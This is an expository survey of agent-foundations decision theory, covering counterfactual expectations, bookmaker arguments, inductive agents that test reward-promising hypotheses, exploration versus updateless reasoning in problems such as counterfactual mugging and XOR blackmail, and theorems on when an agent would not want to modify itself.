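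*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* gives a more general guarantee for a family of proof-based agents. If the outcome of a problem provably depends only on the agent's action, not on how the agent chose it, such an agent can do at least as well as any other agent in the same logical framework. This requires a proof system that can prove what the other agent does and what outcome it gets. The proof system therefore has to suit the problem, and any fixed version of the agent fails on some problem designed against it.

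A commenter on Garrabrant's post concluded that the two-bill problem comes from approximating an ideal reasoner, not from the ideal itself. Eisenstat replied that agents which learn from experience instead of proofs will require new ideas.

### Beliefs about untaken actions as a separate kind of belief

One proposal is to stop calculating beliefs about untaken actions from conditional probabilities. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski gives the agent a separate set of counterfactual expectations, where C(U | a) is the utility the agent thinks it would get if it took action a. The agent doesn't calculate C(U | a) by dividing by the probability of a, so it is defined even if that probability is zero.

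Demski, following Eisenstat, compares this approach to the invention of probability theory. The probability axioms do not determine what anyone should believe about the weather. They only rule out beliefs that don't fit together, such as a 70% chance of rain and a 70% chance of no rain. On this view, a theory of counterfactuals should likewise look for a few basic constraints and leave the rest to the agent. The first constraint is

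C(A | B) and B together imply A

If A would be true if B were true, and B is true, then A is true. So a belief about what an action would bring about has to be right whenever the agent takes that action, and the agent can test the belief by taking the action. No rule forces it to run such tests. It takes whichever action looks best, counting any value it sees in the information.

Demski calls a theory "permissive" if its only axioms are this one and other weak ones, and he thinks such a theory allows too much. His example is a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the small box. The large box contains $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to one-box, and nothing otherwise. Two hypotheses compete in the agent's market, where p is the market's probability that the agent will one-box.

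| | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Physical hypothesis | 10p | 1 + 10p |
| Logical hypothesis | 10 | 1 |

According to the physical hypothesis, the contents of the large box are fixed and the agent's choice can't affect them. According to the logical hypothesis, the contents match the choice. If the agent is almost certain to two-box, two-boxing is worth about 1 under both hypotheses. They differ only on the value of one-boxing, which the agent is unlikely to do, so the round gives the market little evidence about which hypothesis is right.

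The hypotheses disagree more when the agent's choice is uncertain. Suppose p is one half and the physical hypothesis sets the prices, so a contract on one-boxing costs 5 and a contract on two-boxing costs 6. A trader that believes the logical hypothesis buys the one-boxing contract, which it thinks is worth 10, and sells the two-boxing contract, which it thinks is worth 1.

- If the agent one-boxes, it receives 10, and the trader gains 5 on the first contract. The market now knows that the large box was full. By the physical hypothesis, two-boxing would have brought 11, so the price of the second contract rises from 6 to 11 and the trader loses 5.
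- If the agent two-boxes, it receives 1, and the trader gains 5 on the second contract. The market infers that the large box was empty, so the price of the one-boxing contract falls from 5 to 0 and the trader loses 5.

The trader correctly values whichever action the agent takes, but only breaks even. No later event settles the contract on the untaken action, so the market's estimate of what two-boxing would have brought can stay at 11 forever. Demski concluded that traders who hold the logical hypothesis do not seem able to profit, though he left a full check as an open question.

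If the market refunded all bets on the untaken action, the same trader would instead gain 5 whichever action the agent took, and the logical hypothesis would soon dominate. The agent here is undecided, and refunds stop an untestable belief from wiping out the profit on a tested one. With an enforcing trader, refunds have the opposite effect, protecting a false belief about an action that the agent never takes.

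However, refunded bets give an agent no information about an action it never takes, so Demski thought that an agent relying on them would most likely still need the chicken rule.

One can also dispute that the belief in 11 is false. A causal decision theorist would accept the belief, because the large box did contain $10 when the agent chose. Eisenstat at one point defended it on the grounds that the agent might think the predictor fills the box only when the agent one-boxes as an experiment, and would leave it empty if the agent one-boxed for the reward. No experiment could refute this. Demski replied that even if the belief is reasonable in that strange case, a learning rule should not protect it forever, because an agent ought to be able to learn the value of the $10 bill simply by trying it.

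### The bookmaker's argument

Demski's other objection to the permissive theory is that a bookmaker can exploit an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. In the example of the boxes above, the agent gives one-boxing a probability of one half before it decides. Its counterfactual expectation for one-boxing is $5, but its conditional expectation is $10 because it knows that the predictor is perfect.

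The bookmaker offers a ticket that is void if the agent two-boxes. If the agent one-boxes, the ticket pays one cent for every dollar the agent wins above $5.

1. Before deciding, the agent treats the ticket as an ordinary bet on what will happen. There is a 50% chance that it one-boxes, wins $10 and collects 5 cents, so the ticket is worth 2.5 cents. The agent buys it for 2 cents.
2. While deciding, the agent uses its counterfactual expectations. If it two-boxes, the ticket is void. If it one-boxes, it expects to win $5, so the ticket pays nothing. The bookmaker offers 1 cent for the ticket, and the agent sells.
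3. The agent has lost 1 cent, whichever action it takes.

The bookmaker knows nothing that the agent doesn't know, and the agent learns nothing between buying and selling. The stakes are small so that the ticket doesn't influence the choice of boxes.

The argument works only for actions with positive probability. According to *Dutch-Booking CDT*, an earlier version of the argument, the agent's loss is proportional to that probability. If the agent gives one-boxing a 1% chance, a similar ticket is worth only about a tenth of a cent. The argument therefore barely constrains beliefs about actions that the agent is nearly sure to avoid, and it can't help an agent that is certain it will take the $5 bill.

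Whether the agent faces a guaranteed loss also depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose the agent one-boxes only when an exploration rule overrides its choice, and any sale of the ticket is part of that choice. When the rule fires, the agent still holds the ticket and collects on it, so it is not guaranteed to lose.

### A compromise between two kinds of expectation

Demski rejects using conditional expectations for everything, even though this seems simpler if counterfactual expectations should equal conditional ones. The reason is the Troll Bridge problem. An agent that relies on conditional expectations refuses to cross the bridge, whatever it believed at the start, by the argument from Löb's theorem given earlier.

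Demski's preferred compromise is an agent whose conditional and counterfactual expectations agree in practice, although it doesn't compute one from the other. Suppose both expectations are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying put. The first step in the argument about the troll is to assume that the agent has proved that crossing yields −10. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing would then collapse, but its counterfactual expectation could stay at 10. The agent would then cross for a good reason, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. A proof of disaster therefore doesn't imply that the agent stays put, and the rest of the argument fails without that step. When there is no such proof, the conditional expectation also stays at 10, so a bookmaker has no difference between the two expectations to exploit.

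A troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski replies that this troll would punish everyone who doesn't follow evidential decision theory, and that agents who follow it don't cross anyway. Nobody could cross safely, so refusing to cross would no longer be a mistake.

Demski described the problem of counterfactuals as "mostly settled" if the mathematics worked out, but most of that mathematics did not exist. The compromise needs axioms that bring the two kinds of expectation together as the agent learns, without letting a proof override a counterfactual belief. Demski did not have such axioms. One candidate is a new kind of refunded bet whose price need not follow proofs about its condition. Adopting it would mean giving up the ratio formula even where the formula is well defined. Demski also had no theorem about what the resulting agent learns. Later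 commenters asked whether anyone had seriously attempted the mathematics, and one outlined a theory with similar aims that also lacked an account of learning.

### Hypotheses that promise rewards

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, take a more radical approach and assign no value to untaken options. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions, each time picking an option and receiving a reward between 0 and 1. The agent is evaluated only by the rewards it receives.

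An example shows why they avoid counterfactual rewards. One option always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 1 if the agent's program picks the first option, and otherwise 0. Whenever the agent takes the first option, the second appears to have been worth 1, but an agent that takes the second always gets 0. Learning algorithms are often judged by regret, the gap between the reward the agent received and what it would have received from a better option. A deterministic agent always does badly here by that standard, even if it takes the 1/2 every time, which earns it the most reward.

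Along with each choice, the agent states an estimate of its reward. A hypothesis is a program that, in each round, recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent tests a hypothesis by following its recommendation. The record of the hypothesis is a running total over its tests:

record = sum of (reward received − reward promised)

A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions:

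- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** Take any hypothesis in a chosen class, such as all programs that run within some time limit. Either it promises more than the agent's own estimate in only finitely many rounds, or its record sinks towards minus infinity over the rounds in which it does so.

The agent can therefore keep rejecting a hypothesis that promises a high reward only if it keeps testing the hypothesis and the reward keeps falling short of the promise. The requirements not to overestimate and to test hypotheses are each easy to meet alone, because an agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and one that always estimates 1 never has to test anything.

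Together they solve the two-bill problem. Suppose the 5 is worth 0.5, the 10 is worth 1, and an agent always takes the 5 and estimates 0.5. One hypothesis recommends the 10 and promises 1. Each test of it yields exactly 1, so its record stays at 0 and the agent may reject it only finitely many times. From some point on, the agent's estimate must be 1. Since the agent can't overestimate on average, its average reward must also approach 1, so it takes the 10 on all but a vanishing share of days.

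### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by describing one. It holds an auction on each day n.

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that.
2. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder and adopts the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives an allowance. The i-th hypothesis on the list gets, for example, 1/(n × i²).

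Suppose the first hypothesis recommends the 5 and promises 0.5, and the second recommends the 10 and promises 1. Neither has any money on day 1, so they tie. If the first wins the tie, it collects 0.5 and can afford its full bid from then on. The second receives allowances of 0.25, 0.125, 0.083 and 0.0625, so it has 0.52 at the start of day 5. It wins that day's auction, pays 0.52 and collects 1. It can now afford to bid 1, and the agent takes the 10 every day after that.

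An enforcing trader would have no power in this auction. A hypothesis that treats the 10 as worthless can promise 0 for it, but this doesn't lower other hypotheses' bids. To stop the agent from taking the 10, a rich hypothesis would have to recommend the 5 and outbid its rivals. If it bids 1 and receives 0.5, it loses half a point a day with no refund.

The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. Otherwise, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis and so would violate the coverage condition.

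Two further theorems give lower bounds on such an agent's long-run average reward. If a fast program can always identify an option whose reward is at least a certain amount, the agent's average is at least the average of those amounts. The agent's average is also at least the average reward of an option whose results no sufficiently fast program can predict. Suppose the reward for one option is a remote binary digit of pi and the reward for another is a known amount x. A hypothesis that recommends the digit and estimates its reward at slightly less than 1/2 builds up a good record. If the digits are unpredictable in this sense, the agent learns to choose the digit when x is below 1/2 and to take x when it is higher.

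### What promises replace

Comparing hypotheses by the average reward the agent receives when it follows them can mislead if the agent tests them under different conditions. Suppose the agent can choose between payments of 0.2 and 0.4 on poor days, and between 0.6 and 0.9 on rich days. One policy always takes the larger payment. Another takes the smaller one on rich days. If the agent tests the first policy only on poor days and the second only on rich days, the averages are 0.4 and 0.6, so the worse policy has the higher average.

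Random testing would remove this bias, as it does in a medical trial, but promises can remove it without randomness. The better policy can promise 0.4 on poor days and 0.9 on rich ones, and following it always yields the promised amount. An agent that settles for 0.6 on rich days therefore has no justification for rejecting that policy.

Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can almost always randomise in practice, but they don't want a theory of rational choice to depend on it. They also object to minimising regret, the standard that usually goes with randomising. In one version of Newcomb's problem, p is again the probability of one-boxing. One-boxing pays 1/4 + p/2, and two-boxing pays p/4 more. An agent that always one-boxes earns 0.75, and one that always two-boxes earns 0.25. But the regret is p²/4, which is 0.25 for the one-boxer and zero for the two-boxer, so an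 agent that minimises regret earns as little as possible.

### Are these tests exploration under another name?

The auction must meet two conditions much like those on density-zero exploration. Each hypothesis must receive an unlimited total allowance, so that a run of bad luck can't permanently stop it from bidding. The average daily allowance must also shrink to zero, because the allowance limits how much the agent can overestimate. The example above uses the same 1/n.

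One difference is that a hypothesis can save its allowance. If the exploration rate is 1/n, a trader that bets only on days that are powers of two may still be betting after exploration has stopped happening on those days. In the auction, a hypothesis that makes promises only on those days also collects its allowance on all the others, so its savings grow without limit until it can afford to win.

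Another difference is that the agent tests an option because a hypothesis promises a high reward for it, so it doesn't have to try options that every hypothesis rates as bad. This gives little protection from traps, however, because the class of all fast programs includes one that recommends the fatal option and promises a reward of 1. Unless the agent already estimates a reward that high, it eventually has to test that program. The theory also counts only the immediate reward of each choice, not any harm to later rounds. Designers could leave dangerous hypotheses out of the class, but they would have to know which options are dangerous.

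The allowance above can also delay tests, both fatal and useful, for an extremely long time. The tenth hypothesis on the list receives a hundredth as much as the first. If it were the only one to recommend the 10, it would need about 3 × 10²¹ days to save enough to outbid a promise of 0.5.

### What predictors make of the tests

Oesterheld and colleagues say their agents learn to one-box in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is always right, the agent gets the large reward every time it one-boxes, even when it is only testing a hypothesis. A hypothesis that recommends one-boxing and predicts the large reward therefore never overestimates.

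The result is different if the predictor can't foresee the tests. In the version where one-boxing pays 1/4 + p/2 and two-boxing pays p/4 more, suppose the predictor knows only that the agent one-boxes on 1% of days, so p = 0.01. If a hypothesis promises 0.75 for one-boxing, each test pays only 0.255, so the hypothesis's record worsens and the agent may reject it forever. Two-boxing pays 0.2575, which gives the agent evidence that two-boxing is slightly better. Garrabrant's objection therefore applies to these tests as much as to random ones.

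But the tests can be predictable. The auction involves no randomness and, unlike a self-predicting agent when it explores, does not act against anyone's forecast. A predictor that knows the hypotheses and past rewards, and has time to run the auction, can foresee each test. In the same game, one-boxing then yields a reward of 0.75 and two-boxing yields 0.25, so the agent learns to one-box. This gives the auction the main advantage of predictable exploration, but only against predictors with enough computing power. A predictor that knows only the agent's habits would still mislead the agent.

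The conditions also leave the agent much freedom in when it runs its tests. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of their agents can settle into almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed move. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, each player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting, and mutual cooperation pays each 2, so two such agents can learn to cooperate. Some standard learning methods always end in defection.

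The proof constructs agents that test tempting hypotheses only in rounds when the other player is defecting to punish them. A hypothesis that recommends defection and predicts a payoff of 3 therefore gets only 1, which worsens its record. The agents keep cooperating because they never test defection against a cooperating opponent. The theorem also allows much worse patterns. Two agents could defect against each other in 99% of rounds and cooperate in the rest, since this gives each of them an average of 1.01.

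## Whether exploration is compatible with updateless reasoning

Exploration helps an agent only if it changes its behaviour in response to the results. But an updateless agent sets aside some of what it has learned and follows the policy that looked best beforehand. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) traces updateless decision theory (UDT) to Wei Dai, who introduced it in 2009. A UDT agent asks what it would have wanted to commit to if it had considered in advance that it might end up in its present situation.

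Exploration conflicts with updateless reasoning when a policy does harm in one situation and good in another that did not occur. An agent that explores in the first situation observes only the harm.

### A bet on a digit of pi

The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009. In the version with a "logical coin", the result depends on a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of pi is odd or even. A reliable predictor offers these terms:

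- If the digit is odd, the predictor asks the agent for $100.
- If the digit is even, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 had the digit been odd.

Before the agent works out the digit, it considers odd and even equally likely. A policy of paying is then worth

1/2 × 10,000 − 1/2 × 100 = 4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.

Suppose the agent plays every day with a new digit, which it works out before it acts. When the digit is odd, it usually refuses to pay but explores by paying 1% of the time. Each time it pays, it loses $100 and gets nothing in return, so it learns that paying is worth −100 and refusing is worth 0. When the digit is even, it has no choice to make, so it can't credit any money it receives to an action.

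If the predictor takes the exploration into account, it pays out on about 1% of even days, and the agent averages $49.50 a day. If the agent explored on 10% of odd days, it would average $495. The agent earns more the more often it explores, yet every experiment is evidence against paying, because the reward never arrives on a day when the agent pays. The predictor's ability to foresee the experiments therefore doesn't change what the agent learns, although it helps in Newcomb's problem.

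One can dispute that the agent ought to pay. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing once the agent knows that the digit is odd, and on that view the experiments give the right answer. But an agent that follows either theory would want to commit to paying if it could do so before learning the digit. This is harder to think about with a logical coin than with a tossed one, because an odd digit of pi could not have been even.

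### A bit hidden from the predictor

Garrabrant presented a related problem as the second of two obstacles for agents built on logical inductors. This problem remains even if the predictor foresees all exploration. The first obstacle was that an agent cannot observe the results of actions it does not take.

The agent again chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The predictor is far more powerful than the agent, but the agent knows a random bit that the predictor does not. The predictor can work out exactly what the agent would do given either value of the bit. When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward if the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 bill had the bit been 0. With a reward of $100, the main policies compare as follows.

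| Policy | Total if the bit is 0 | Total if the bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always take the 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| Take the 5 if the bit is 0 and the 10 if it is 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.50 |

The third policy is the best, but an exploring agent does not find it. When the bit is 0, no reward is available, so the 10 is worth $5 more. When the bit is 1, the reward depends on what the agent would have done with the other bit, which it can no longer control, so the 10 again looks better by $5. The agent therefore learns to take the 10 in both cases and misses the reward.

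If the agent did not know the bit either, predictable exploration would work. Whenever the agent explored by taking the 5, the predictor would foresee it, and the agent would get an average of 5 + 50 = 55 instead of 10. The agent fails in the original problem because it knows the bit before it chooses.

Garrabrant thought such cases come up all the time. Someone with no secret to protect may still refuse to answer certain questions, despite some social harm, so that refusing gives nothing away when they do have one. Poker players likewise want their behaviour with one hand to reveal little about the other hands they might hold.

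The problem also makes the agent unstable. Before it learns the bit, it can foresee that it will take the 10 either way, and it would prefer to commit to taking the 5 if the bit is 0. An agent that could edit its own code would therefore replace its decision theory.

A Bayesian agent could solve this by returning to its prior and choosing a complete policy from there. A logical inductor has no such prior. Its beliefs change as traders win and lose money, and its later prices can't be separated into its early prices and a list of observations to remove. According to Garrabrant, an attempt to supply a suitable prior through "universal inductors" did not work.

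### Blackmail and the missing letters

XOR blackmail goes wrong for a different reason. As before, the letter comes only if exactly one of two things is true: a disaster with a 1% chance has happened, or the agent will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter. Suppose the disaster costs the agent $1,000,000. Paying does not prevent it.

Suppose the agent's policy is to refuse blackmail, but it explores by paying 1% of the time, and the blackmailer foresees this. There are four cases.

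| | The agent would refuse | The agent would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | Letter (0.99%) | No letter (0.01%) |
| No disaster | No letter (98.01%) | Letter (0.99%) |

Whenever the agent receives a letter and refuses to pay, it finds that it has lost $1,000,000, but when it pays, it has lost only the $1,000. It wrongly concludes from these experiments that paying saves it $999,000, and it starts to pay deliberately. Further experiments reinforce the mistake, because whenever the agent receives a letter and refuses, there has still been a disaster.

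Yet always paying costs $10,990 on average, compared with $10,000 for never paying, because the disaster is equally likely either way.

When the agent explores, it chooses at random, as in a randomised trial, but the blackmailer decides which cases enter the trial. The blackmailer never sends a letter when the agent would have paid and the disaster happened anyway, so the trial leaves out the cases that would have shown that paying does not help.

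Making exploration more predictable helps in Newcomb's problem but does harm in this blackmail problem. If the blackmailer could foresee only the agent's usual choice, an agent that usually refuses would get letters only after disasters. Paying as an experiment would cost it an extra $1,000 and prevent nothing. An agent that usually pays would get letters only when there was no disaster, and would save $1,000 by refusing as an experiment. Both agents would learn to refuse. So no single level of predictability gives good evidence in every problem, at least for an agent that compares its options after reading the letter.

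### Exploring before the information arrives

The argument for compatibility is that an agent can experiment from the standpoint that updateless reasoning recommends. Under policy selection, the agent uses an early market state to choose the rule that later beliefs will follow, and it explores at that stage. Demski showed that this gives the updateless answer to both the logical coin and blackmail problems.

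In the bet on pi, the early market's prices do not yet reflect the digit. When exploration selects the policy of paying, the digit is even about half the time, and the agent then receives $10,000. This policy earns an average of $4,950 and refusing earns nothing, so the market learns to select the policy of paying. In the blackmail problem, the experiments now include the days without a letter, so they show that the policy of paying costs more. The same method should handle Garrabrant's hidden bit if the agent selects its policy before it learns the bit.

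An updateless agent of this type needs exploration as much as any other, because it still compares policies by their conditional expectations.

The method works only if the early market really lacks the relevant information. That depends on f, the function that sets how early the agent selects its policy. On day 1,048,576, some possible choices give these early states:

- The square root of n gives the market of day 1,024.
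- The logarithm of n to base 2 gives the market of day 20.
- Taking that logarithm twice gives the market of day 4.

Suppose the bet concerns a digit that the market works out by day 500. An agent that uses the square root already knows the digit when it chooses its policy, so it refuses to pay if the digit is odd. An agent that uses the logarithm pays, but it must rely on the beliefs of day 20, which may be close to nonsense. If it takes the logarithm twice, it can handle bets on even easier digits, but it can't use the market of day 20 until n has more than 315,000 digits.

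Demski sees a real trade-off, because an agent has to take crazier possibilities seriously to accept the bet for coins that are easier to compute. His results describe only behavior in the limit, so they don't help a designer choose f. One commenter suggested using an even earlier market to decide how to use the early one, but the designer would still have to choose where to start.

Another commenter on Demski's post pointed out that setting aside too much knowledge or too little could be a serious error. An AI that sets aside too much could give up control to beings that we don't think exist, because it took them seriously in its early beliefs, while one that sets aside too little could miss chances to cooperate with others.

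Sometimes even the earliest state contains too much information for updateless reasoning. In an example from the same post, a creator examines an agent's code and runs the agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would prefer not to plant flowers, but it would rather plant them than never exist. The early market can favor planting if its prices leave open whether the agent exists. But if the agent starts with axioms about itself or with sense data, it can immediately infer that it exists, and no choice of f removes that knowledge.

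Policy selection also locks the agent into its choice. Demski would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without wanting to change its own design. He thought policy selection was unlikely to lead to one.

He had tried a different method earlier in 2017. In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, he considered whether solving Garrabrant's first obstacle would also solve the second. If an agent could reliably tell what it would have earned under another strategy, it could use that information in place of a prior. But this would require a theory of counterfactuals, which exploration was meant to make unnecessary.

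### Smaller problems as earlier rounds

An agent that faces the bet only once might still learn about it from smaller bets of the same kind. In 2018 Demski introduced the informal idea of logical time, in which one computation comes before another if the second depends on the first. If a chess player imagines moving a bishop, sees that this loses and makes a different move, the player is logically later than the imagined game. An agent is likewise later than any similar problem small enough for it to work through. Demski concluded that every game is a repeated game, even if the players meet only once.

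This supplies some of the missing evidence for the bet on pi. An agent facing a bet on the trillionth digit can look at bets on the first million digits, about half of which are even. It can see that agents with a policy of paying lost $100 in some of these bets and won $10,000 in others.

But the agent also has to evaluate a policy by its results across all these rounds. Demski noted that agents based on logical induction do not do this. They learn from similar agents in similar situations, but they consider only the utility of the current decision, and paradoxically do worse even on that decision. An agent that already knows its digit is odd will compare itself with earlier agents whose digits were also odd, all of whom lost money by paying.

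Demski had already devised a rule that scores each strategy by its average performance so far. This rule can recommend paying, but whether it does depends on which earlier rounds count. If more than about 99% of the digits in the sequence are odd, the average result of paying is negative and the rule recommends refusing. To get good choices from the rule, the designer has to solve the difficult problem of choosing the right sequence.

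Jack Gallagher, in discussion with Demski, proposed a criterion that rules this out. Researchers may analyse a decision problem as a sequence, but the agent should not know what the sequence is. It should search for comparable problems and judge for itself how relevant they are. An agent would need to do this in practice, and none of these proposals explains how.

### Pseudocausality

Kosoy argues that a decision theory should be judged by what an agent can learn, and that repeating a problem is the simplest way to let the agent learn. Ordinary reinforcement learners learn to one-box in a repeated Newcomb's problem if the predictor foresees each choice, but they fail in counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail even when those problems are repeated.

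Kosoy's alternative is infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which a hypothesis can describe some regularities of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis can specify that a predictor is always right without specifying how it works. The agent chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result under its hypothesis. Kosoy claims that if the environment meets a condition called pseudocausality, these agents converge to the payoff an updateless agent would get.

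Roughly, this condition means that the environment never penalises an agent for what it would have done in a situation that had no chance of arising. Variants of Newcomb's problem with a transparent large box illustrate the difference between environments that meet this condition and those that don't.

- Suppose the predictor fills the box only if the agent would take just that box on seeing it full. An agent that would take both boxes finds the large one empty. It loses money because of what it would have done with a full box, which it had no chance of seeing. This violates the condition.
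- Suppose the predictor instead considers what the agent would do on seeing the box empty. An agent that would take both boxes finds the large one empty and does take both. The penalty now comes in the situation that the predictor asked about, so the condition holds.
- Suppose the predictor considers the full box but sometimes makes mistakes. Every agent then has some chance of seeing a full box, and the condition holds again.

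In the last case, the predictor's mistakes keep the probability of every relevant situation positive, just as exploration keeps the probability of every relevant action positive.

A repeated bet on fresh coins appears to meet the condition, since each result has a probability of one half. In the blackmail problem, the letter also has a positive probability whichever policy the agent follows. If the claim is right, learning and updateless behaviour are compatible in a large class of repeated problems. The claim does not settle what an agent should do about a single digit it already knows, because the other result then has a probability of zero.

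Kosoy also wants to cover one-off decisions. In a proposed framework, an agent first learns from something like thought experiments, then uses what it learned to act in the physical world, including near traps. The computing power available for the first stage serves as logical time. Kosoy reported having only vague ideas about one-off games in which agents can read each other's source code but must first learn from experience what the code means.

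### What an agent gives up by not learning

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on updateless reasoning about logic, argued against compatibility in 2024. Soto sees a basic trade-off between learning a fact, which helps an agent in every problem where the fact matters, and setting it aside, which lets the agent coordinate with the versions of itself that would have found the opposite. For example, an agent that expects a bet on the trillionth digit of pi has a reason not to learn that digit, and it faces the same choice about every other fact it could learn.

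Soto argued that learning everything and then deciding which facts to use only moves the problem to that decision. If the decision depends on all the facts, they have already influenced the agent's behaviour. Otherwise, the agent decides in ignorance, as any updateless agent does.

In a separate comment about betting markets that choose policies, Soto applied this to learning guarantees. Whenever the agent chooses not to update on something, it gives up the guarantee that it will eventually learn the best policy. Experiments can correct a false belief only if the agent lets their results change its behaviour.

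Soto considered counterfactual mugging unlikely to come up, but thought that bargaining often has the same structure. In Chicken with the payoffs used earlier (4 for swerving, 5 for going straight unopposed, 0 for a crash), a driver who waits to see what the other does can avoid a crash, but the other can exploit this by committing to go straight. If both drivers start out 90% sure that the other will give way, each expects 4.5 from immediately committing to go straight, compared with 4 for swerving. Both commit before thinking any further, and they crash. Thinking longer might have shown them the danger, but each feared that it would also weaken their position.

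Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent is still willing to learn. It responds to new information as its earlier self would have wanted, so information should never harm it. Soto agreed, but said that the argument did not depend on agents being afraid of information. The agent still has to decide from its prior which facts may influence its actions. Agents with different priors will decide differently, and some will make bad commitments that later evidence cannot undo.

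Another commenter suggested that agents should learn freely from their own calculations and be updateless only about what they observe. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, but it would refuse to pay in the bet on pi. The commenter accepted this loss because such bets seemed rare. The compromise is attractive for most practical purposes, and it would remove much of the conflict with exploration, since a logical agent learns largely by running calculations. Soto doubted that other agents would all accept the same limit, and pointed out that some might profit by ignoring it.

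Soto also described unpublished work by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, in which updateless policies are not very hard to compute and do well in the long run. The results assume that the environment contains few facts that would harm the agent if it learned them. Soto compared these facts to traps, which must also be few for an exploring agent's guarantee to hold.

*UDT1.01*, a series of posts, tries to adapt updateless decision theory to agents with limited computing power. Its algorithm limits how much other possible situations can influence a decision. If those situations rarely matter, an action's ordinary effects usually determine what the agent does, and it can rely on its latest beliefs about those effects. The agent or its designer again has to choose the size of the limit.

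### Letting the prior change

Some supporters of updateless reasoning accept that the prior has to change over time. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) considers an agent that has committed to a policy and then becomes aware of a possibility it had never thought of. The agent adds the possibility to its prior and reconsiders its commitment, but does not otherwise update on what it has seen.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a repeated bet on a single coin toss. The predictor asks the agent for money, and the agent pays. A week later the predictor asks again, explaining that it is still using the original toss. The agent's prior still gives each result a probability of one half, so its calculation is the same and it pays again. At $100 a week, it loses $5,200 in a year with no chance of winning. An agent that explored by refusing would save $100 each time, but a strictly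 updateless agent would ignore this result.

Soto was not convinced that open-minded updatelessness removes the trade-off, but thought it helps identify which partial commitments look safe given current knowledge of games. Whether it can do more is disputed.

Demski and colleagues suggest a more precise answer to the question of when to learn. They modify the bet so that the coin has an unknown bias and the agent sees some demonstration tosses first. With the amounts used above, it matters how the predictor decides whether to pay out:

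- If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the tosses it actually saw, the agent should use them to estimate the bias. It should pay unless the estimated chance of being asked for money is above 100/101, or about 99%.
- If the predictor averages over every sequence of tosses that the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the tosses and always pay.

So an updateless agent should learn from evidence exactly when the predictor takes that evidence into account. The results of exploration could play the same role as the demonstration tosses.

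Demski and colleagues generalise this by dividing an agent's expected utility into branches, one for each thing it might observe. For a policy π, the total is

E(U | π) = sum over observations o of P(o | π) × E(U | π, o)

An agent can safely update on its observation if its response to that observation barely affects the probabilities of the branches or the utility in the other branches. In the bet on pi, the response to an odd digit changes the value of the even branch from 0 to $10,000. In the blackmail problem, the response to the letter changes the probability of receiving one from 1% to 99%. Most everyday decisions have neither effect, so an updateless agent would learn from its experiments like any other agent.

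For uncertainty about logic, this is still a proposal. Demski and colleagues call the prior of such an agent "terrible", because a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. They want an agent that recovers from a bad start by updating unless it has a good reason not to, but they don't yet know how to build one. One difficulty is defining an observation for an agent whose beliefs change just because it thinks for longer. They describe unpublished work by Eisenstat that treats the agent's whole list of beliefs as the observation, but say several problems remain.

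### Stability theorems

Garrabrant had complained that an exploring agent would want to replace its own decision theory. Demski and colleagues prove the first theorems giving conditions under which a UDT agent would not want to. The simplest covers an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. If the agent's utility depends only on its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself, because it could choose the same behaviour directly.

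For real agents, which make their decisions one at a time, the proof needs further assumptions. One very demanding assumption is that the agent knows how valuable its best future choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They also expect that any realistic theorem will have to limit self-modification, because an agent cannot learn by experiment whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea. The full consequences of such a change never arrive within a finite time.

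A later manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, uses exploration to weaken the demanding assumption. It combines UDT with the inductive agents of Oesterheld and colleagues, which test hypotheses by following their recommendations. The agent considers pairs of situations and lists every combination of responses to them. It commits to trying each combination infinitely often, while the share of rounds spent exploring shrinks to zero. The manuscript proves that the agent's estimated advantage from modifying itself, averaged over all rounds, also shrinks to zero.

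In the manuscript, density-zero exploration supports updateless reasoning. The agent does not need to know in advance how good its future choices will be, because it measures the value of each combination of choices. Without the commitment to explore, the manuscript's argument requires other assumptions, and the agent may settle on a stable policy that is not the best available.

The theorem requires many rounds, so it does not apply to an agent that makes only one decision. It also assumes that the reward for each combination has a constant average. This excludes traps, which would keep rewards low whatever the agent did afterward, and predictors that respond to the agent's habits instead of its current policy.
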